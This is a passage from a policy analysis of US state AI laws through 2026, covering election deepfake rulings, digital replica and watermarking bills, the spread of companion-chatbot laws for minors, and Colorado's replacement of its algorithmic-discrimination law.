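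In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing Act 191, which prohibited recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The Babylon Bee, a satire site, had challenged the law. Park ruled that it discriminated by content and by speaker and so restricted protected political speech, according to The Washington Times (2026). Such a law survives only if the state can show a compelling need and has chosen a narrow way to meet it. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

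These rulings leave most state election deepfake laws in place. Public Citizen lists 33 states that have enacted one. Hawaii's is no longer in force, and Massachusetts' expired in February 2025, which leaves 31. California still counts because it has other statutes, including AB 2355, a disclosure rule for campaign ads. A federal trial judge's decision about one state's law also doesn't bind courts in other states.

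The Hawaii ruling is more worrying for other states because it struck down a disclaimer rule, and most states rely on disclaimers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes that rule as central to the law. Defenders of the remaining laws can point to differences in wording. Hawaii punished people for creating a risk, whereas Maryland requires intent and harm, and Louisiana's penalties depend on damage or deception. I suspect narrow laws will do better in court but catch fewer deepfakes.

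Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) recommend this approach in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. They argue that a liar can get around a narrow definition of AI by switching tools, while a broad definition can cover ordinary photo editing. They also note that Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI during California's June 2026 primary to manipulate footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Election officials now worry more about this kind of fake evidence than about fake candidate ads. Laws about candidates would miss a doctored video of a counting room that shows no candidate, and in many states nobody would have an obvious right to complain about it.

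These laws spread partly because Public Citizen makes them easy to introduce. *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* offers model bills on sexual and election deepfakes that legislators can adapt. The group's staff will fit the text to a particular state and help with the campaign. The tracker also helps by showing legislators which other states have acted.

Only five states had election deepfake laws before 2024. Montana became the 25th in 2025 and Maryland the 30th in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* and *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. The pace has slowed, and some governors have resisted. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in 2025. Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024, one of them partly on First Amendment grounds, before the state adopted its 2026 law.

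It is unclear how much the laws have changed campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. Langehennig cautions that the count includes harmless uses, so it doesn't show how many ads broke a law.

### Voices and likenesses

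Laws on digital replicas, meaning AI copies of a real person's voice or appearance, mostly build on the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name and image. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice to the state's existing protection and lets people sue those who supply a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorized copies. Tennessee therefore had a form of tool liability two years before Minnesota.

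California regulated digital replicas of performers through contracts and estates. AB 2602 voids contract terms that would let a studio replace a performer with a replica if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union. AB 1836 protects dead performers by letting their heirs sue. The likely victims of these replicas have agents and unions to argue for them, which private people don't.

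Some states' deepfake laws protect the public as well as candidates. Arizona's HB 2394 lets candidates and any citizen of the state sue over digital impersonation, according to a list of 2024 bills carried by Common Dreams (2025). Pennsylvania's SB 649 of 2025 made it a crime to pass off a forged digital likeness as genuine in order to defraud or injure someone. Public Citizen nonetheless counts both as election laws. Forgery and fraud were already crimes, so Pennsylvania's legislators were again extending familiar offenses to deepfakes.

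### Labels and watermarks

Legislators have had less success with bills that would make AI companies mark everything their systems produce. The mark can be a visible label, information stored in the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the image or text that software can detect.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, searched bill trackers and European sources for legislation on such measures from January 2022 to early January 2025. They found 43 documents, of which seven became law. Those seven are the European Union's AI Act and six of the 32 state bills. None of the ten bills in Congress passed.

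Six of the 32 bills passed (19%), which is a good rate for state AI bills. But four of the six (from California, Colorado, Utah and Wisconsin) also appear on Public Citizen's list of election deepfake laws, and Florida's SB 1680 is mainly about a government technology council and AI-made child pornography. Only California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, requires AI companies to build marking into their products. The sample is small, and because one of its sources was Public Citizen's tracker, it contains more election bills than a random sample would.

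The difference fits the pattern in the other deepfake laws. A general labeling bill protects anyone who might later be fooled, rather than a particular victim. It imposes a duty on companies that may have done nothing wrong, and it does not extend an older offense. Legislators also have to settle technical questions. Fábrega and colleagues found that bills used "watermarking" inconsistently, sometimes for hidden patterns and sometimes for every method of tracing content. Six of the bills did not define AI.

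Labels may also do less than their sponsors hope. Most chatbots don't look for the digital labels that California now requires, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed 2026, Brennan Center for Justice). Langehennig cites two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated barely changed people's willingness to share it. In another study she cites, people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label.

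## Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is designed to have a continuing personal or emotional relationship with its user. At the end of 2025, only California and New York had laws written for such products. By September 2026, twelve states did, and Brennen calls companion chatbots the most active area of state AI regulation that year.

### The first two laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother sued the app's developer. Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026), a report on Hawaii's chatbot bills, mentions the lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. California's second chatbot law is named after him, according to Xinhua's *California tightens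 child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

Legislators could extend an existing offense to cover people who make nude deepfakes, since these usually have a human maker. The messages that Setzer and Raine received were generated by chatbots, so legislators wrote duties for the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. At the start of each session and every three hours after that, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI. They must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $15,000 for each day of violation, which help pay for suicide prevention, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. The law has no special rules for children.

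Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 that October. Its basic disclosure rule is weaker than New York's because an operator must identify the chatbot as artificial only where a reasonable person would be misled. But for users it knows to be minors, the operator must repeat the notice every three hours, add a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The self-harm duty resembles New York's but also requires the operator to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking and to publish its protocol. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) adds that SB 243 includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue instead of leaving enforcement to the attorney general.

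According to Rogers (2026), child-safety groups backed SB 243 at first but later argued that the technology industry had watered it down. They preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Newsom vetoed it hours after signing SB 243. AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes his concern that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Most of the 2026 bills followed SB 243 in regulating how a chatbot behaves toward children, but Connecticut adopted something close to the standard Newsom had rejected.

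### The numbers for 2026

Published counts of the bills differ mostly because of their dates. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported a list of about 70. The law firm Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) put the number at 78 in 27 states after Oregon's bill passed in March. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) at first described its list as nearly 100 bills, and had 126 from 37 states by 19 November. Brennen's figure of more than 100 by 1 July falls between those two figures.

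The counts of laws are harder to reconcile. In late June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026, but it lists only eleven, and two of those, California and New York, had acted in 2025. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) names the same eleven. The other nine passed their first such laws in the first half of 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii followed on 14 July, so the count of twelve states in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) was correct on 1 September.

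Brennen counts 14 laws by 1 July, five more than those nine, because NYU's category includes laws that are "similar" to companion chatbot laws. Of the nine states, five have Democratic trifectas and four have Republican ones, counting Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature as Republican. Brennen reports six Democratic and eight Republican, so most of the additional laws come from Republican states. Tennessee's law making it a felony to train AI to act as an emotional companion is a likely candidate.

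New Hampshire and Texas are not among the twelve states, but both have related laws. New Hampshire made it child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage a minor to self-harm, use drugs or take part in sexual conduct, the ABA Journal reports. Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm.

California's governor signed two more chatbot bills on 10 September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes both as amendments to SB 243, so they increase the number of chatbot laws but not the number of states that have them. In June, New York's legislature passed another companion chatbot bill and a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled children's toys. The governor had until the end of the year to decide on them.

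The ten new state laws and California's two make 12 laws from FPF's 126 bills, or just under 10%. The figure is rough because FPF's list covers all kinds of chatbots and some bills were still pending, but it is less than half the rate for deepfake bills and close to the rate for AI bills in general. Chatbots were the busiest subject because legislators filed so many bills, and those bills did not pass at an unusually high rate. The rate by state is higher, because legislators introduced chatbot bills in 37 states and 11 of those states, or about 30%, enacted at least one.

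### Oregon's law and six bills like it

Oregon's Senate passed SB 1546 by 26 votes to 1 and its House by 52 to 0, according to Baker Botts. Nobody publicly testified against the bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026).

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is stricter than California's first law in several places. Its rules for minors apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using rewards to keep the minor talking, or from pretending to be lonely or distressed when the minor wants to leave. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's attorney general cannot enforce the law, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion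 Law* points out, so enforcement depends on private lawsuits.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska had the same structure as Oregon's, with changes that would help chatbot companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service. All six limited lawsuits, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to enforce the rules. The bills also narrowly defined when an operator counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

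The similar wording of the bills makes a shared source very likely. Oregon's law lists four things that a chatbot should not do with a minor: claim to be human or sentient, simulate emotional dependence, engage in romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play a romance between an adult and a minor. Idaho's bill, Arizona's bill and Georgia's first draft list the same four items in the same order. But the six bills resemble one another more than they resemble Oregon's law. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) as introduced and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) all regulate a "conversational AI service", a term that Oregon does not use. The Iowa General Assembly's *Senate File 2417* and a proposed amendment in South Dakota also use the term. The Idaho, Colorado and Georgia bills all ban "points or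 similar rewards at unpredictable intervals", an idea that Oregon's law words differently.

The dates also make it doubtful that the other states copied Oregon's finished law. An Arizona House committee approved its bill on 12 February, a week before Oregon's Senate first passed SB 1546. The other states may have worked from Oregon's bill as filed, or Oregon and the others may all have drawn on an earlier draft that was circulating.

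Google seems the most likely source of the bills' wording, though the evidence is circumstantial. Transformer found that the company had supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that a Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but told Transformer that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the big technology companies, accused lobbyists of supplying whole bills and then using proxy groups to make support look local.

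Outside groups commonly supply legislators with bill text, often openly. Public Citizen does it for deepfakes, and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned against the clauses in these six bills, has its own model bills. Unusually, nobody has claimed the draft here.

### The three disputed clauses

Idaho's bill exempts "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", unless the larger program is itself a conversational AI service. The first versions of Colorado's and Georgia's bills use the same words. Such a law would protect a child who opens ChatGPT but probably not one who uses a chatbot inside a social network, even if the two products behaved alike. Transformer named Meta and Google as companies that could benefit from the exemption, though the law would presumably still apply to their stand-alone chatbot apps.

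Idaho's bill says that nothing in it shall "support a private right of action under any other law". Arizona's and Hawaii's bills include the same clause, which seems intended to stop a bereaved family from using a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Idaho allows civil penalties of $1,000 per violation up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if those are higher, while Minnesota's nudification law allows $500,000 for a single unlawful use. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce such laws and often have to ask for money. Oregon's arrangement has the opposite weakness, since nobody can act until someone has been hurt.

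Under the narrow knowledge test, the rules for minors apply only where an operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Jaisimha called such wording a "technical loophole", since a company could strongly suspect that a user was 13 and do nothing. Sam Hiner, who directs the Young People's Alliance, feared that the bills would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem while children stayed unprotected. Compared with Oregon's law, the bills deserve these criticisms. But the rules for minors in California's SB 243 applied only where the operator actually knew that the user was a minor. That test is at least as narrow, so the variants did not fall below the first state's standard on this point.

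Most of the bills changed a good deal after Transformer's article. Only Idaho's is certain to have kept all three clauses.

| State | Chatbots inside other services | When the rules for minors apply | Who enforces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Covered | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Injured users | Signed 31 March |
| Idaho | Exempt | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Attorney general | Signed 1 April |
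| Nebraska | Exempt as of March | Narrow test as of March | Limited as of March | Enacted by 1 May |
| Georgia | Exempt at first, then covered | Operator knows or should have known | Attorney general | Signed in May |
| Colorado | Exempt at first, then partly covered | Operator knows, after estimating age | Attorney general, as introduced | Signed 29 May |
| Arizona | Exempt as of March | Operator knows | Attorney general | Vetoed 19 June |
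| Hawaii | Exempt as of March, then covered | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | The state | Signed 14 July |

Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee, but the state enacted its law within weeks. Georgia's Senate had already dropped the exemption by March. The state's final bill was strict enough that CCIA (2026) asked Governor Brian Kemp on 2 April to veto it, objecting among other things to a requirement that parents have access to all of a child's conversations, but Kemp signed it. Colorado legislators added a duty to estimate users' ages, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) exempted a built-in chatbot only if it was not designed to simulate emotional companionship and was not part of a social media platform. Advocates who had fought over the early drafts celebrated the result, including Healthier Colorado in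 its press release *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026).

Hawaii's bill regulated "conversational artificial intelligence services" until late in the legislative process. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 CD1* (2026), the version that became law, replaced that term with a definition of "AI companion" close to Oregon's. It dropped the old definition's exemptions but kept the ban on private lawsuits and the narrow knowledge test.

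Arizona's bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 1, but Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she wrote in her veto message that the bill would have prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to act. Arizona's was the only one of the six bills to fail, and it failed because of a clause that critics had identified in March.

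The histories suggest that a template can get a bill introduced in many states at once but has much less influence on the final law. They also suggest why companies supported so many of these bills. Google's representative told Hawaii legislators that Gemini, the company's chatbot, already had content safeguards and suicide protocols. A law that requires what a company already does adds little expense, and if it also prevents private lawsuits, it protects the company from greater liability.

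### What counts as a companion

States define companion chatbots in three ways. California and Washington define them by what a system can do. California's law covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) say the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, because a general assistant can probably meet those needs if a user wants it to. Gluck thinks the same approach could also cover tutoring programs.

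Oregon and Hawaii cover a chatbot only if it is designed to simulate a relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions, covering any service open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it offers companionship.

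Raine was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. ChatGPT can remember past sessions and discuss personal matters, but it is not clear that it starts emotional conversations unprompted, as Oregon's definition requires. Oregon's law, which child-safety advocates treated as the better model, may therefore not cover the product in one of the two best-known cases. Idaho's law has a wider reach and almost certainly covers ChatGPT, but it contains exemptions, caps penalties, and provides weaker remedies than Oregon's.

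Businesses worry instead that the definitions are too broad. CCIA asked whether Georgia's definition would cover customer service bots, or wellness apps that respond to users' goals. IAPP's *A view from DC* warned that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily end up running a regulated companion. Most of the laws have exceptions that address part of this concern, but the exceptions have their own problems. Washington, for example, exempts educational tools only if they are narrowly tailored to the curriculum and don't offer open-ended companionship, so a good tutoring bot that chats with students might not qualify.

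### Age checks and parents

Rules that apply only to known minors give operators a reason not to learn users' ages. Requiring operators to find out means collecting sensitive data from adults too, since they must check everyone to identify the children. Bagchi raised this objection even to Hawaii's narrow test, telling Transformer that "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive" and arguing that the bill could push companies into checking ages anyway. CCIA added that stores of identity documents and face scans attract thieves.

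Brennen found a partisan split in 2026, with Republican-backed bills more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. The enacted laws only loosely match that split. Three states make operators establish or estimate users' ages: California and Colorado, which are Democratic, and Georgia, which is Republican. Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach features that can generate sexually explicit content. Parental controls are common in both parties' laws.

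Part of the reason is that Republicans disagree with one another. Many on the right support parents' authority, but many also oppose digital identification. Arizona's Republican legislature amended its bill to bar operators from requiring a digital ID for access unless federal law required it, and to bar anyone from citing the law to set up a social credit system. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, observed that Idaho's bill did not specify how a service should determine a user's age. Hawaii's Democrats also wrote into their law that regulation should avoid the mandatory collection of identity documents.

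California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, addresses the incentive to avoid learning users' ages more directly than the other laws do. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so it can no longer avoid those obligations by not knowing who is a minor. For apps, the phone's operating system will do most of the work. Under another California law, it will collect the user's age at setup and pass on an age bracket. Operators of web chatbots will have to follow regulations that the attorney general was due to finish by the end of 2026. The proposed rules allow facial analysis, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. They do not allow operators to rely on users typing in their own age.

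Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin that July. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. By default, a child can talk to a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits, and they can block access entirely for a child under 16. Long-term memory and push notifications are off by default. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, co-wrote it.

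Some legislators want to keep children off companion chatbots altogether. A Minnesota bill, SF 1857, would have banned minors from using chatbots for recreation. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, argued in *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) that children would get around a ban with their parents' information or a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. In Congress, the GUARD Act would bar anyone under 18 from AI companions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

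### The harm legislators have in mind

The chatbot laws imply a fairly definite account of how the harm happens. In this account, a lonely or distressed child meets a product that passes itself off as a friend. The product keeps the child talking, as it was built to do, and fails to get help when the child is in danger. The company that made it should have taken care to prevent this.

All twelve states require disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users, according to Tobey and colleagues, and all but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors. Hawaii's findings describe features that increase engagement, such as "simulated relational attachment", and cite a March 2026 verdict in which a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over the safety of its platforms for children. Hawaii's legislators evidently saw chatbots as the next version of a problem they knew from social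 media.

The rules against deception are probably the weakest part of these bills. A reminder that the chatbot is not human helps someone who has forgotten, but most people who open ChatGPT know it is software and can become attached to it anyway. States have nonetheless put much effort into the timing of these reminders. MultiState found that five states require them every three hours for all users and four require them every three hours only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require them every hour for minors. Gluck expects some companies to show hourly reminders to everybody because that is simpler than working out which rule applies to whom. The rules about chatbots' behavior seem more useful, because a chatbot that pleads with a 14-year-old not to log off is manipulative even if the child knows it is software.

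The duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, is stricter in some states than in others. Most states require "reasonable measures" to prevent particular outputs. Connecticut's test is much harder to pass. It forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product can engage in certain harmful interactions. California requires a risk assessment before release and independent audits afterward. ITIF argued in 2025 that vague duties of this kind would lead companies to overcorrect and make companions harder for everyone to use. Colorado's attorney general has started to clarify them with draft rules, published in August, that list what the office would consider in judging a company's measures, including whether it tested and monitored its safeguards and kept records of what it fixed.

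Adults get much less protection than minors, even though an adult can be just as isolated as a teenager. In most states, adults are entitled to a notice and a referral to a crisis line. A few laws cover more than suicide and self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats of violence to others, and Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Several laws also bar chatbots from posing as licensed therapists.

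California, Oregon and Washington all require operators to disclose how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. These counts don't measure how many users then contacted the service.

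## Discrimination by automated decision systems

Employers, lenders and landlords use software to score the people who apply to them, and the scores can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. A hiring program trained on a firm's past choices may give higher scores to people who resemble those the firm used to hire. Civil rights law already forbids much of this, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that a program was involved and almost never sees how it scored everyone else.

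State legislators have written dozens of broad bills on discrimination by automated decision systems since 2024. One became law, in Colorado, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, and both chambers had passed it within four weeks, by 8 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

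The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which were those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Coloradan got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. To be a substantial factor, the AI's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing it, so a program that ranked résumés counted even if a recruiter made the final choice. The act did not cover spreadsheets, calculators or spam filters unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

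Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful effects, so a company could violate the act without meaning to discriminate. A company that took the steps the act specified was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

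If an employer with 200 staff bought a résumé-ranking program, the vendor had to give the employer documents on the training data, the program's known limitations and how the vendor had tested for discrimination. The employer had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the software. The assessment was a written review of the software's purpose, its input data, whether it posed a risk of discrimination, and what the employer was doing about that risk.

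The employer also had to tell applicants beforehand that it was using the program. It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a person where technically feasible. If the vendor or the employer found that the program had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessments and the risk program if they did not train the system on their own data, but they still had to use reasonable care. Insurers already subject to Colorado's 2021 law on their use of data and algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent rules. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

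The House vote was 41 to 22, with about half a dozen Democrats joining most Republicans against the bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but sent legislators a letter saying he worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, leaving time for changes. The delay also gave opponents more than twenty months to contest the law before anyone had to comply.

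### Workday's model bill

Some of the ideas in Colorado's law came indirectly from Workday, a company that sells hiring software. More than half of the Fortune 500 use its human resources programs. In early 2024, journalists obtained a draft of Workday's model bill marked confidential, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Central parts of the draft closely resembled bills that legislators had introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

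Workday promoted its ideas fairly openly. Chandler Morse, its top lobbyist, told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Another executive presented the company's ideas to a working group of legislators from many states. The group was run by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had earlier used the same method to spread a data privacy law. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted Morse in the press release for her bill.

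Unlike the template behind the chatbot bills, this one had an acknowledged author. Workday denied lobbying on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, though bills there matched its draft. The denial is quite possibly true, since a legislator can borrow text from a colleague in another state without meeting the company that wrote it.

Critics objected most to the model's test for which systems it covered. The rules applied only to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer could say that its recruiters made the decisions, and the model provided for no independent audit that might show otherwise. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital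 rights group, added that such an employer would not have to tell workers it was using AI. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that the model gave workers no right to sue.

Workday defended the test as a way to separate decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop". It also defended impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, as a "tried and tested tool".

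The distinction is real but hard to apply to hiring. If a program ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 20 files, a human has chosen among the 20 and the program has rejected the other 280. Neither the employer nor the vendor has much reason to call that "controlling". Workday also had an interest in whether such software counted as "controlling". Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing the company over more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software, and alleged that the software was more likely to reject people who were Black, older or disabled. Workday said the suit had no merit.

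Scherer told The Colorado Sun that SB 205 "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday replied that it had dealt with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Rodriguez said Connecticut's bill had influenced his, so both accounts can be true. By the time Colorado's bill passed, it used a "substantial factor" test, which covers most of the systems that the "controlling factor" test would have exempted. Workday congratulated Polis and said it hoped other states would align with the law. A firm that sells the same software everywhere may well prefer one somewhat stricter rule to several different ones.

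### The bills that followed

By March 2025, bills on private-sector AI were pending in twenty states, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025). Only some of them concerned discrimination, and all of the broad discrimination bills failed.

Virginia's HB 2094 came closest. It passed the House of Delegates by 51 votes to 47 (VPAP, 2025), at a time when Democrats held 51 seats. Its sponsors had tried to make it easier on companies than Colorado's law, and observers saw it as more business-friendly, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still urged Governor Youngkin to veto the bill, arguing that states should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied the effect on smaller firms. Youngkin vetoed it on 24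 March, calling its framework "burdensome" (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*), and the House sustained the veto on 2 April (Plural Policy, 2025).

The concessions also lost the bill its natural allies. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had testified against the bill because companies could decide for themselves that it did not cover their systems. In EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), a staff lawyer was "pleased to see it vetoed". In January 2026, Democrats gained control of Virginia's governorship and both legislative chambers, which removed the threat of a Republican veto. They passed the study law, HB 797, but no general law on discrimination.

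Texas kept a discrimination rule in HB 149, the final version of Giovanni Capriglione's much-reduced bill, but changed it to prohibit developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse outcome for one group is not enough on its own to prove that intent. Colorado's 2024 law would have covered an unintentionally biased résumé program, while the Texas attorney general would have to show that someone intended the program to discriminate.

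In Connecticut, Maroney's 2024 bill failed, reportedly after the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto, and the weakened SB 2 failed in 2025. The narrower CART Act passed in 2026. Its first requirements took effect on 1 October, including one that employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

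Illinois is the main exception to this run of failures. HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and AI Law Tracker lists it as in force since January 2026. The amendment covers only employment and extends a statute employers already had to obey, much as legislators extended revenge-porn laws to cover deepfakes.

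### Colorado replaces its law

Companies began proposing changes to SB 205 well before it was due to take effect. In December 2024, the software trade group BSA (2024) gave legislators a marked-up copy with a narrower definition of "high-risk". SB 25-318, a 2025 bill to amend the law, failed under pressure from the technology industry. In a special session that August, the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but left the duties unchanged, as BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) notes in a later update. One passage of CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), from the University of Denver's tracker team, wrongly describes the delay bill as a new transparency act.

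In October 2025 Polis convened a working group with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital. On 17 March 2026 the group unanimously proposed to repeal SB 205 and replace it. xAI sued over SB 205 in April, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace (2026), *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

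Four days later Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced SB 26-189. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). No witness opposed it outright at its first Senate hearing, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association, which had called the 2024 process "rushed", testified in favor. Union representatives, Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

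The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the old act's duties to look for and prevent discrimination but keeps most of the rights of people affected by the decisions.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that assists in a decision and could change it | Software whose output affects the decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
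| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Deployers, with an exception for small ones | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Training data, limitations, tests for discrimination | Training data, limitations, instructions for use |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
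| After an adverse decision | Main reasons; chance to correct data | System's role, within 30 days; chance to correct data |
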